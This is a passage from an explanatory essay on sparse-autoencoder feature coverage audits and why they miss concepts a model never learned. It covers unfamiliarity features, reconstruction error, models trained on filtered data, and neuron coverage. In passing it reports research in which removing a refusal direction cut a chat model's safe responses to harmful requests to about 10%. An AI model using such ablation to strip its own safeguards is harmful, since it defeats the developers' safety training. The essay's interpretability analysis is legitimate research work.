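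One useful idea in the appendix is that a dictionary can merge concepts just as a cluster merges features. If texts with gapbunssa activate only a feature for awkwardness, any awkward conversation in the dataset makes the word look covered, which is false coverage. We could measure this with the merge error formula by replacing the list of features with a list of concepts that doesn't come from the model. The SAE would then have an error like any other method. Clustering the same model's activations would not help, because it too can only separate texts that the model represents differently.

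### What the audits take from outside

The FAC audit also draws on sources outside the audited model. People wrote many of the anchor texts, a different model judges which features are relevant, and the test scores depend on human labels. Each of these brings in information that the audited model may lack, which raises the question of whether any of it can affect the FAC score.

The anchor data may well contain unlearned concepts. Suppose the company adds 500 real group chats with gapbunssa to its anchors. The audit still uses the dictionary to process those chats and records only which features fire. If no feature fires on the word, F(P) does not change. More anchor data can add features from the dictionary to F(P), but it cannot add new features to the dictionary.

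The relevance labels have a similar limit. GPT-4o mini might have learned the concept of gapbunssa even if Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has not, but Li and colleagues ask it only to describe and rate existing features, so it can remove a feature from the list but cannot add a concept. Asking a labeller to start from the task and list what it requires would be a different kind of audit.

Test scores are the strongest case, because they do reflect what a model gets wrong. Human annotators labelled the queries in the toxicity test, and these queries do not overlap with the anchor data. If some of the toxic queries used slang the model had never learned, the classifier would probably miss them and its score would fall, but FAC would not. The correlation of 0.95 between FAC and the toxicity score doesn't rule this out. Suppose none of the synthetic datasets contains the slang, and this lowers every classifier's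 score by four points. The correlation would stay the same, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change it. A strong correlation is therefore good evidence that covering more of the listed features helps, but it doesn't provide evidence that the list is complete.

### When related features give a warning

The claim that an unlearned concept cannot lower the score holds strictly only when texts with the concept activate the same features as texts without it. Real text rarely meets this condition exactly. For example, a message with gapbunssa is also in informal Korean and probably about something embarrassing, and the model has features for both.

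Suppose the company's dataset contains only formal Korean, while its anchor data includes group chats. A feature for informal Korean fires on the anchors but never on the dataset, so the audit lists it as missing. If the company then asks Korean speakers to write informal messages, a few of them may use gapbunssa. In that case, the audit would have helped the dataset cover an unlearned concept without detecting it. However, the audit would stop listing the feature as soon as one informal message activated it, even if no one had used the word. And if the company let the audited model write the messages, as FAC does by default, the word would be unlikely to appear.

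A related feature also carries only a weak signal. In the example where the word occurs in 10% of task texts and 0.1% of the dataset's, suppose a feature for informal Korean fires on 60% of texts with the word and 20% of texts without it, and no other feature reacts. It then fires on 24% of task texts and about 20% of the dataset. KL(P_Z ‖ Q_Z) rises from 0 to about 0.005 nats. The total is still 0.367, so ε_cond still contains almost 99% of the difference. FAC doesn't detect even this small signal, because it records only whether a feature ever fires, and this one fires on both the task texts and the dataset.

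Bohacek and colleagues are somewhat more likely to get an indirect warning of a missing concept, because their performance scores depend on the right answers. They suggest that low performance on a feature may reveal a "flawed or partial" representation, which the model has but cannot apply well. That is plausible for a partly learned concept, but a concept the model has not learned at all could only lower the scores of other features.

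### Concepts the model knows but does not use

One could also reply that the audits were never meant to find unlearned concepts. *Qwen-Scope* comes closest to making this argument. It cites research to support the view that pretraining supplies the concept of harm and safety training only links it to refusing. On this view, the purpose of a small training set is to make the model act on what it already knows, so a list of what it knows is the right one to check the set against.

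Other results in the same paper support this. The Qwen Team used 4,000 English examples to find features that fire more often on toxic text than on clean text, then flagged any new text that activated at least one of a handful of these features. With no further training, this rule reached an F1 score above 0.90 on 1,000 other examples. (F1 combines the share of toxic texts the rule catches with the share of flagged texts that are toxic, and its maximum is 1.) The dictionaries came from base models, which have had no safety training, so the concept of toxicity was evidently already there. After training on general instruction data alone, Qwen3-8B complied with 73% of harmful requests. Adding 8,000 real safety examples cut this to 22%. So few examples would probably not have been enough if the model had also needed to learn what harm is.

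Still, "already knows" is a matter of degree. The features the team found in English worked well on Russian and French but much less well on Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. The model may use other features for toxicity in those languages, or represent the concept less well. Some harmful requests also depend on new knowledge, such as a request for a drug by a street name coined after the model was trained.

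Bohacek and colleagues considered describing benchmark questions with a separate text-embedding model instead of the audited model's own features. They decided against it, partly because the resulting gaps would no longer reflect anything the audited model represents. Using the model's own features makes sense for someone who wants to know which of its concepts the benchmarks fail to test, but it is the wrong restriction for the company with the Korean chats, which most needs to find a concept the model never learned.

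The reply successfully defends the method's purpose, but it also limits what a high score can mean. We can safely read 100% as "the dataset covers the task" only if the task requires nothing beyond the list, and the audit cannot check that.

### Whether fine-tuning adds features

The argument about known concepts would be stronger if fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, rarely created new features. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that it mostly recombines the features a model already has. They compared six base models of 2 to 9 billion parameters with the chat versions that developers had fine-tuned from them. For each base model, they trained SAEs at three depths on 2 billion tokens of general text, then tested how well these SAEs could rebuild the chat version's activations.

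The dictionaries transferred fairly well, even though some activations had changed. The share of variance they failed to explain rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to chats, and by another 2–3% when the model changed too. Depending on the layer, 13% to 17% of tokens had clearly different activations in the two versions of a model. On those tokens, the chat version typically used different features from the same dictionary, and only 10% to 50% of the features active in either version were active in both.

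Galichin and colleagues then studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls whether it refuses. They tried to rebuild this direction from the 64 features in the base dictionary that responded most to harmful instructions in the chat model. Removing the rebuilt direction from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests about half the time. Features selected in the same way from the base model's activations worked much less well, and only 5 of the 64 features appeared in both sets. This is good evidence that fine-tuning had put existing features to a new use.

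This experiment is weaker evidence that nothing new had appeared. The rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the real one, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it left about 74% of the real direction's squared length unexplained. On the tokens whose activations had changed, the dictionary's error was 0.3 to 0.7 times as large as the change itself. Some of that error is normal for any SAE, but it would also include any new feature, because a dictionary trained on the base model has no entry for one. The experiment therefore has the missing-feature problem too. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge rival studies that trained dictionaries on both versions of a model, or on the difference between them, and found features specific to fine-tuning, including ones for using tools and for apologising. They describe their own account as more complete, "though not exhaustive".

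If fine-tuning mostly redirects existing features, then a list of those features includes most of what a small dataset is likely to change, which supports using such a list in coverage audits. But it would also suggest that an unlearned concept is a more serious problem than an uncovered feature. A few messages may be enough to make a model act on a concept it already knows, while a concept it has never learned may need many more examples, or more pretraining. None of the fine-tuning that Galichin and colleagues examined was designed to teach a new concept, so their experiments don't measure how many examples that would take.

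### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during its tests, has the same problem. Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) warns that it measures only code that exists. Suppose a function can return a fatal error, a recoverable error or success. The programmer writes code to handle the fatal error but forgets the recoverable one, so the program treats it as success. Tests that produce a fatal error and a success run every line, so coverage is 100%. A test that produces a recoverable error would expose the bug, but it runs no new lines and so looks "redundant".

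A benchmark question about gapbunssa might likewise activate only features for informal Korean and awkwardness, which other questions already cover. Someone who used the redundancy measure in *Qwen-Scope* to shorten the benchmark could then remove the only question that showed the model had not learned the concept.

The programmer's code, however, includes a comment that lists all three results, so a careful reader can spot the missing case by comparing the comment with the code, whereas a dictionary of features has no such comment. Even a written specification doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can have gaps of its own. *Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) describes omissions in design and requirements as well as in code.

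In 2017, a testing system called DeepXplore adapted the idea of code coverage to neural networks by introducing neuron coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines neuron coverage as the percentage of neurons that at least one test input activates. FAC is very close to this measure, with relevant SAE features in place of neurons. Neuron coverage proved easy to maximize. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought it close to 100%, and reports that networks still showed faulty behaviour on unusual inputs after coverage was complete. FAC is harder to maximize because each text activates only a small fraction of the features in a sparse dictionary.

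Later neuron-based measures did not clearly do better. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), only 3 of 30 configurations showed a positive correlation between one of the criteria and the number of faults found. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) found many of the measures insensitive to how many defects a test suite could detect. Yang, Shi and colleagues confirmed in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) that searching for failures by coverage was less effective than searching with gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the output. But they also found that retraining a network on the failures from the gradient search did not repair the ones that coverage had found, so coverage was finding a different kind of failure.

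Some researchers have tried to fix neuron coverage by measuring activations more precisely. A criterion from 2023 is meant to describe the full range of each neuron's output, because a simple on/off threshold loses most of that information. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) disputes whether it succeeds. This dispute doesn't matter for unlearned concepts, because even a perfect description of every neuron would cover only the features the network has.

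These disappointing correlations do not carry over to FAC, which has a much better record and is used to guide the writing of training data, whereas neuron coverage was meant to judge whether tests would find faults. But *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), a paper on image recognition, raises an objection to neuron coverage that also applies to FAC. High neuron coverage implies that a test set exercises many of the features a network learned in training, but this may only mean that the test set has the same biases as the training set. A network trained on well-lit photographs of animals learns features for well-lit animals, and a test set of more such photographs could activate all of those features without including any animals in the dark.

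## What happens inside a model that meets a concept it never learned

A network trained on photographs of well-lit animals still computes activations for a photograph taken at night. Similarly, a language model computes an activation for every token it receives, including words it learned nothing about. An SAE represents that activation as a mixture of the features it already has, and a coverage audit counts those features as it would for any other input.

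### How familiar features stand in for penicillin

TypewriterLM is a useful example because we know roughly what it cannot have learned. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Alexander Fleming coined the word "penicillin" in 1929. Suppose an auditor trains an SAE on this model and audits a set of medical questions that includes "Can I take penicillin for a throat infection?"

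The tokenizer probably has no entry for "penicillin", because Luo and colleagues built its vocabulary from the historical text, so it splits the word into fragments such as "pen", "icill" and "in". The model's layers then combine the fragments with each other and with the rest of the question. "Take" and "infection" suggest a medicine, and the ending "-in" suggests a chemical, as in "glycerin". The fragments might also suggest a mould, because biologists had used the name *Penicillium* since 1809. The activation at the end of the word may therefore extend along directions for medicines, chemicals and moulds, but it can't extend along a direction for antibiotics, because the model never formed one.

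The SAE then has to describe this activation. The kind that Li and colleagues use keeps the 20 strongest features at every token, so even a completely strange word gets 20 features. Some of them might look like this (the features are invented for illustration):

| Feature | What activates it in the penicillin question | Another question that activates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking a medicine | "take", "for a throat infection" | "Can I take quinine for a fever?" |
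| Names of chemicals | The ending "-in" | "Is glycerin safe to swallow?" |
| Moulds and fungi | The fragments "pen" and "icill" | "Why does damp bread go mouldy?" |
| Diseases of the throat | "throat infection" | "Is diphtheria catching?" |

An audit like the one by Li and colleagues would record all four features as covered, whatever activated them. An auditor who sees "Taking a medicine" and "Diseases of the throat" marked as covered could easily conclude that the dataset deals with treating throat infections, which would be false coverage. Deleting the penicillin question would not change the audit's results, as long as the questions in the last column stayed.

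Many of the active features would be even less specific. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) reports that many active features track punctuation, formatting or broad quantitative language, even on text from a single domain. The relevance ratings in the audits by Li and colleagues and the Qwen Team should remove most of these features. Bohacek and colleagues start from the whole dictionary, so their coverage figures include them.

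A model of classical Chinese provides a real example of guessing a word's meaning from its parts. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained the model on books selected as written before 1840, then gave it the start of a sentence about the "fire-wheel carriage", a mid-nineteenth-century word for the train. The model continued it with "so named because it has the force of fire". An earlier version, accidentally trained on some twentieth-century text, correctly continued with "what is now called a train". Liu picked this prompt from fourteen as an illustration. It shows only the model's output, but that output is what we would expect if the features for fire and vehicles were active and nothing represented trains.

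A description can activate a concept that a model has learned, but even the name can't activate one it never learned. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy. They fire when the model reads about a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, even though the text never uses the word "preeclampsia". When researchers suppressed these features, the model stopped suggesting a question about the woman's vision, which preeclampsia can affect, and suggested one about her appetite instead.

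Stand-in features can still carry useful information if the model knows the concept and only the SAE has never seen it. *PEAK* (2026) describes an image generator that had already learned what the video-game character Mario looks like, and an SAE trained on prompts that never mentioned him. Comparing prompts with and without Mario still turned up SAE features that responded to him. An edit guided by these features made the generator's pictures of Mario much less recognisable while mostly preserving other objects. TypewriterLM never learned about penicillin, so the mixture of features for that word can only contain what the model gets from the spelling and the surrounding words.

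### Features that fire on unfamiliar names

Even if a model has no feature for a concept, it may have one for unfamiliarity in general. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for such features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and had the models complete facts about them. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then gave each SAE feature a score, based on its activation at the last token of the name:

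s = (share of unknown names that activate the feature) − (share of known names that activate it)

To find a general signal, the researchers chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest. In Gemma 2 2B, this feature fires on "Michael Joordan" and on the non-existent film "20 Angry Men". A second feature, chosen in the opposite way, fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

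The first feature also affects the model's behavior. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened it in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer almost all questions about unknown names and even declined a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model made refusals much rarer. They also found that the feature's activation had almost no correlation with how predictable a token was, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that the feature just marks improbable tokens.

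An auditor cares most about names the model could not have learned. Ferrando and colleagues tested this case with 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. The last column shows how often the "unknown" feature fires on ordinary web text.

| Model | New songs that activate the "unknown" feature | New songs that activate the "known" feature | Web tokens that activate the "unknown" feature |
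| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% | 2.6% |

The "unknown" feature fires on new songs far more often than on ordinary text, but it misses almost half of those songs in the two Gemma models and about a quarter in Llama. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some titles may have been in the training data. Others may consist of ordinary words, which look familiar even when the song is new. A new concept that reuses an old word, such as "ghosting" for cutting off contact with someone, would look familiar too.

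The feature has a higher hit rate in Llama, but it would also fire about 26,000 times in a million tokens of web text, compared with 5,000 times in Gemma 2 2B. Many of those firings would be correct, because the web is full of obscure names, but someone would still have to check which ones matter for the task.

### Why the signal does not name the missing concept

Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism, which explains why a flag of this kind contains so little information. Features for "can't answer" are on by default whenever the model acts as a chat assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, and also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. If the model recognises the name, features for known people and known answers suppress both groups. The model therefore answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked the same question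 about Michael Batkin, who is not a famous athlete.

In this mechanism, the unfamiliarity signal is on by default and stays on unless a recognised name switches it off. The signal doesn't have to contain any information about the missing concept. If a feature fires equally on an unknown song and an unknown city, an auditor can't use it to work out what either one is, only to find the token where it fired.

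The default can also switch off when it shouldn't. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the known-name features were weakly active, and when researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The model had recognised the name, which partly switched off the default, but had not learned the answer. Gapbunssa could cause the same error in a model that recognised the word from repeated exposure but had never learned what it means.

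Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicts errors on questions the model does answer. The best one in a small Gemma chat model fires on phrases like "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, this feature is higher for the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It would still miss many confident errors.

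A detector trained on labelled examples may do better than a single feature. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested one on models that handle images or video as well as text. The detector, a simple classifier, used the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B to separate unanswerable inputs from matched answerable ones. It worked almost as well on the inputs where the model had confidently made up an answer, even when its training examples came from a different dataset. So the activations can contain a warning even when the model makes a confident error. However, these inputs were unanswerable because they lacked information, and a model can detect that without any information about its own vocabulary.

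### Whether a warning transfers to a new domain

An auditor would need the warning to work on untested subjects. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied this for answerability, or whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question. They searched a Gemma 2 dictionary of about 131,000 features for the ones that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions about short passages. For comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use the whole activation.

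The best features were right about 80% of the time on more questions of the same kind, and the probes about 90%. Results varied widely on other kinds of question. Several features worked well on equations with an undefined variable. Only a few worked on questions about celebrities, where the probe did badly, and the features did poorly on yes/no questions about passages. Combining several features improved results on the original kind of question but did no better than the best single feature on the others. The abstract of the conference version describes transfer across domains as ranging from almost random to better than the probes.

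The celebrity questions, about the age of either a real star or an invented person, are the closest to the missing-feature problem because they depend on what the model learned in training. The dictionary at an earlier layer contained good features for this test, but the search on passages had not selected them. A company could therefore have a feature that activates on unfamiliar Korean slang without knowing which feature it is. To find it, the company would need slang it already knew the model hadn't learned.

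If the company has a suspect word, it can also test the word directly. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, compare the model's hidden state h for a question qᵢ about a concept with its hidden state for a version aᵢ that removes the identifying name:

Δvᵢ = h(qᵢ) − h(aᵢ)

They expected questions about a known concept to shift the hidden state in roughly the same direction, and questions about an unknown concept to shift it in scattered directions. They tested this with 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about invented authors, in ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. All nine of their measures separated the two sets. One measure, which ranges from 0 to 2, is the average squared distance between the directions from different batches of questions. It was about 1.2 higher for the invented authors.

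The gap is large, but ignorance may not be the only cause. The Harry Potter questions are about a single fictional world, while the other questions come from a benchmark about many authors, and questions about different people might scatter even if the model knew them all. Comparisons with *Star Wars* gave similar results, but *Star Wars* is also a single world. The method also needs a set of questions about the concept, so an auditor can use it to check a suspicion about gapbunssa but not to discover the word.

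### What an audit could do with an unfamiliarity flag

None of the three coverage audits treats unfamiliarity as a warning. If the company's dataset contains gapbunssa, and a feature for unfamiliar words fires on it and passes the relevance filter, an audit would record that feature as covered. A sign that the model never learned the word would then raise the score. If the dataset contained no unfamiliar words, the audit could list the feature as missing, and the company could fill the gap by adding any made-up name to the dataset.

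The flag would be more useful outside the score. The company could run its anchor data through the model, collect every word on which the unfamiliarity feature fires, and give the list to Korean speakers, who could discard typing errors and personal names and explain the rest. Judging by the results for new songs, the list might miss a quarter to half of the unfamiliar words, and perhaps more, since nobody chose these features to detect slang. The company could still find unfamiliar words that coverage cannot reveal, but only if those words were in the anchor data.

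### Features that exist without the concept

Besides overlooking concepts that have no feature, an auditor can wrongly assume that the model has learned a concept because the dictionary has a feature for it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of a similar size. Another language model then described each sampled feature. They scored each description by having the same language model use it to judge whether marked words in new passages were the ones that activated the feature.

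In the larger models, random and trained weights scored similarly. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that as long as a token always enters the network as the same vector, even random layers can preserve enough of the text's patterns for an SAE to find them. The features would then reflect regularities in the text, without any learning by the model.

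Heap and colleagues did find a difference in what the features respond to. In trained models, features in later layers fire on a wider variety of tokens, which fits the idea that they represent more abstract concepts. In random models, the features mostly respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score for the descriptions doesn't prove that SAEs on trained models find more than this, but they don't claim that the SAEs find nothing more.

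Trained models can also have features for single tokens, especially early in training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) followed features through saved versions of a Pythia model, using a variant of the SAE that reads several versions at once. One early feature detects the fragment "-ans", as in "vans". Later features respond to whole groups of words, such as nouns formed from verbs, and features keep developing in this way even after the model's accuracy levels off.

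A dictionary could therefore have a feature for the written word gapbunssa even if the model never learned what the word means. A labeller that has learned Korean slang might make this harder to notice, because it could label the feature "sudden awkward silences" from ten passages containing the word, adding a meaning that the audited model never learned. One way to check is to test the feature on a message that describes a conversation going painfully quiet without using the word. A feature for the concept should still fire, as the preeclampsia features did for a list of symptoms, but a feature for the spelling should not.

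A feature for the spelling can help the audit by accident, because it appears on the list of gaps if the dataset never uses the word. But the company would then probably treat gapbunssa as a concept the model knows, and have the audited model write a few messages that use it.

### Models with known gaps

The cleanest way to measure the missing-feature problem would be to audit a model whose unlearned concepts we know beforehand. Peleg and colleagues say the ideal test of any method for detecting knowledge is a model trained from scratch without the concept. They consider this too expensive, so they used invented authors instead.

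Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, takes less compute but is a poor substitute. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder on the hidden states of models after unlearning, and the decoder could still recover much of the supposedly forgotten content across three benchmarks and various unlearning methods. A dictionary for such a model might well contain features for the "missing" concepts.

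In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training documents. On questions about the withheld subject that offered no list of answers to compare, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not suffer noticeably.

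Two of their results bear on coverage audits. First, the filtered models did well on questions about the withheld subject when given a passage containing the answer. A model can evidently use its general features to work with an unfamiliar concept while the text explains it. An audit would count all of those features as covered, and an auditor could not infer from good answers in this setting what the model had learned.

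Second, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of text about the withheld subject and still report "substantial resistance" to learning it. The few thousand synthetic examples in a coverage-guided dataset may therefore be far too few to teach a new concept, although one Korean word is much less to learn than a whole field of biology.

Models limited by date offer a wider choice of missing concepts, but text from after the cutoff can get into their training data. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie-1930, a model meant to know nothing after 1930, correctly identified who was US president in 1936. After cleaning his corpus, Liu still found at least four whole books that were probably written after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its editor from 1924. The gap in a model's knowledge can also begin before the official cutoff. Liu's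 model predicts historical records less and less accurately from the 1820s onwards, because the court chronicles that make up much of its later material end in 1820. An auditor would have to search the training text for each concept rather than rely on the year in the model's name.

No one seems to have published a coverage audit of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, or an SAE for them. The same may be true of the models limited by date. A test is possible, however, because O'Brien and colleagues also released an unfiltered model with the same architecture. A researcher could train an SAE on each model, using the same text for both and including text on the withheld subject, then use each SAE to audit a dataset that contains nothing on that subject. The audit with the unfiltered model should list features for the subject as missing. If the audit with the filtered model lists far fewer,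 the difference would directly measure what coverage overlooks.

The researcher would need several SAEs per model to see how much the lists vary by chance, because Cho and colleagues found that dictionaries for the same model differ. The filtered model's dictionary might also contain features for the spelling of technical terms, so the researcher would have to test each apparent match with descriptions that leave the term out.

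## Concepts the dictionary lacks, and what reconstruction error shows of them

An omitted concept is still somewhere in the model's activations. The SAE has no dedicated feature for rebuilding that part of an activation, so some of it should end up in the reconstruction error, x − x̂. The company with the Korean chats might therefore find gapbunssa in the error, even though the audit has no feature for it. This depends on how much of the error comes from omitted concepts, and on whether anyone could pick out one rare word from the rest.

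### How common omitted concepts are

Templeton and colleagues reported that even their largest dictionary lacked features for about 40% of the London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of them. They looked for each concept by giving the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and taking the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude described what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any description specifically indicated the concept. A borough whose feature ranked sixth would count as missing, so the true share of missing boroughs may be somewhat smaller.

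An SAE can miss an important concept because of the text it was trained on. Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model from Alibaba, has a direction in its activations that controls whether it refuses a request. Two SAEs for this model had 32,768 features and 400 million training tokens each, but one was trained on web text and the other on chats. It took more than 32 features from the web SAE to reconstruct the refusal direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE did. This difference was hard to see in explained variance, the usual measure of an SAE's quality, which is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction accounts for. Each SAE explained about 81% of the variance on the kind of text it was trained on, and the web SAE still explained 75% on chats. These results come from one small model with one SAE per kind of text, so the exact numbers may not carry over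 to others.

Which features an SAE learns also depends on chance. Like Cho and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They paired the features of two dictionaries to maximize similarity, and called a feature shared if its direction closely matched its partner's (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in both the encoder and the decoder. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Larger dictionaries overlapped less than smaller ones, and longer training increased the overlap.

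Some of the unshared features were meaningful. In a smaller model, one dictionary had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the second dictionary fired on short fragments inside longer words, often in foreign languages. The second dictionary may still express the citation pattern through several features at once, but an auditor who used it would not find the pattern in its list of features.

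### What an omitted concept does to the error

For example, let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors, where a stands for awkwardness and b for gapbunssa. When the word appears, the model's activation is 3a + 4b, and its squared length is 9 + 16 = 25. If the dictionary contains only a, the best reconstruction is 3a and the error is 4b. The SAE leaves 16/25, or 64%, of the squared length unexplained, and the error points exactly along the missing direction.

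| Situation | Activation on the word | Reconstruction | Unexplained share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The dictionary has both a and b | 3a + 4b | 3a + 4b | 0% |
| The model learned b, but the dictionary lacks it | 3a + 4b | 3a | 64% |
| The model never learned b | 3a | 3a | 0% |

So the reconstruction error is zero both when the dictionary is complete and when the model knows nothing about the word. A low error is evidence that the SAE is working well, but it can't distinguish these two cases.

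Even for the omitted concept, the 64% is only visible to someone who looks at the right token. Researchers usually report error as an average over many tokens. Suppose b occurs once in 10,000 tokens and the activation is 3a on all the others. The total squared length is 9,999 × 9 + 25 = 90,016, of which the error makes up 16, so the average unexplained share is about 0.02%. (Explained variance measures from the average activation instead of from zero. In real text the other tokens vary as well, and they dilute a rare concept in the same way.)

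The example is also too favourable because it puts a and b at right angles, whereas related concepts often have related directions. Suppose instead that a and b have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Then b = 0.6a + 0.8c, where c is at right angles to a, and the activation 3a + 4b becomes 5.4a + 3.2c. The dictionary can rebuild 5.4a but not 3.2c, so the unexplained share falls from 64% to 26%. The awkwardness feature fires more strongly than before because it now also represents part of the missing concept. False coverage appears in the SAE as this stronger firing, and it reduces the error in the cases where the audit is most misleading.

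A real model's activation for an unlearned word would be more complicated than 3a. An SAE might reconstruct TypewriterLM's odd mixture for "penicillin" poorly, so a high reconstruction error could be a weak sign of unfamiliar text, much like the features that fire on unknown names. But that error would still contain no information about antibiotics.

### What real reconstruction error consists of

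In the example, the whole error came from one omitted concept. Real reconstruction error also has other sources, and Engels and colleagues tried to separate them. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They left out the first 200 tokens of each passage, because early tokens are easier for SAEs to reconstruct, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their predictions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

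Their main tool is a matrix B that predicts the error vector from the activation x as well as any linear rule can. It splits the error into two parts:

linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = (x − x̂) − Bx

The split is useful because a concept that the dictionary lacks still has its own direction in x. In the example with a and b, B can keep only the part of x that lies along b, which gives 4b whenever the word appears, so all of the error is linear. An SAE can also make mistakes with the features it has, such as activating one too weakly or at the wrong time. These mistakes depend on the SAE's on/off thresholds, which no matrix can reproduce, so they should mostly end up in the nonlinear part.

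The error was surprisingly predictable. A linear rule explained 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length, depending on the model, the layer and the SAE. Predictions based on the token's identity, or on how badly the model predicted the next token, were much less accurate except in the first few layers. The full error vector is harder to predict because the direction has to be right as well as the length, and a linear rule explained 15% to 72% of its variance.

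Engels and colleagues explain these results with a model of what an activation contains. Suppose it is a sum of n features, plus a part that no short list of directions can describe:

x = w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ + dense(x)

Here yᵢ is the direction of feature i and wᵢ is its strength, which is usually zero. If the SAE has learned only the m most common features, the error is:

x − x̂ = dense(x) + introduced(x) + (wₘ₊₁yₘ₊₁ + … + wₙyₙ)

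The term introduced(x) is the SAE's inaccuracy on the features it has learned. Only the sum in brackets consists of concepts the SAE omits. A concept the model never learned is not among the n features in the first equation, so it cannot appear in the second.

To estimate how much of the error comes from absent features, Engels and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes at a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. As the dictionaries grew, the nonlinear part of the error stayed roughly constant and the linear part shrank. Bigger dictionaries learn more features, so the shrinking part presumably contained features that the smaller ones lacked. They then extrapolated the curve of total error to estimate where it would level off if the dictionary could grow forever. They attributed the gap between a dictionary's actual error and that level to absent features, so the estimate gets smaller as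 the dictionary grows. The curve levels off above the nonlinear part, which suggests that some linear error would remain however large the dictionary became.

This estimate assumes that a trend continues well beyond the dictionaries anyone has trained. It also assumes that the nonlinear part stays constant, but in some other layers that part fell as the dictionaries grew. The researchers tested the method on artificial activations built from known SAE features, adding noise to either the activation or the reconstruction. The estimates correlated with the noise they were meant to measure, at 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for the introduced part. The method didn't work when they built the activations from random directions instead, possibly because real features have a structure that random ones lack.

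Another problem for a coverage auditor is that the estimate measures variance, not the number of concepts. A million omitted concepts that each occur once in a billion tokens would hardly affect the curve. Any one of them would almost certainly be absent from the 247,000 activations that Engels and colleagues used, whereas a concept that occurs once in 10,000 tokens would appear about 25 times.

### Looking for the tokens with high error

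An auditor could avoid averages by sorting the tokens by error and reading the worst ones. This could reveal omitted concepts only if high error indicated that something is missing from the dictionary, and another result from Engels and colleagues suggests that it usually doesn't.

For pairs of dictionaries of different sizes, the researchers tried to predict the larger one's error on each token by multiplying the smaller one's error by a constant. The predictions were good, though they got worse as the difference in size increased, so larger dictionaries mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. If missing features caused that error, adding features should have reduced the error on more of those tokens. When the researchers split each token's error into linear and nonlinear parts, the linear part shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear part stayed mostly the same.

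A list of the worst tokens would therefore consist mostly of tokens that SAEs reconstruct poorly at any size. The company might do better to sort its chats by linear error, or to look for tokens whose error drops sharply with a larger dictionary. Either list should contain a higher proportion of omitted concepts. This follows from the split between the two parts of the error, but Engels and colleagues did not test it as a way to find particular concepts.

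The nonlinear part of the error also contains something the model uses, so it shouldn't be dismissed as noise. When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model, its predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part restored.

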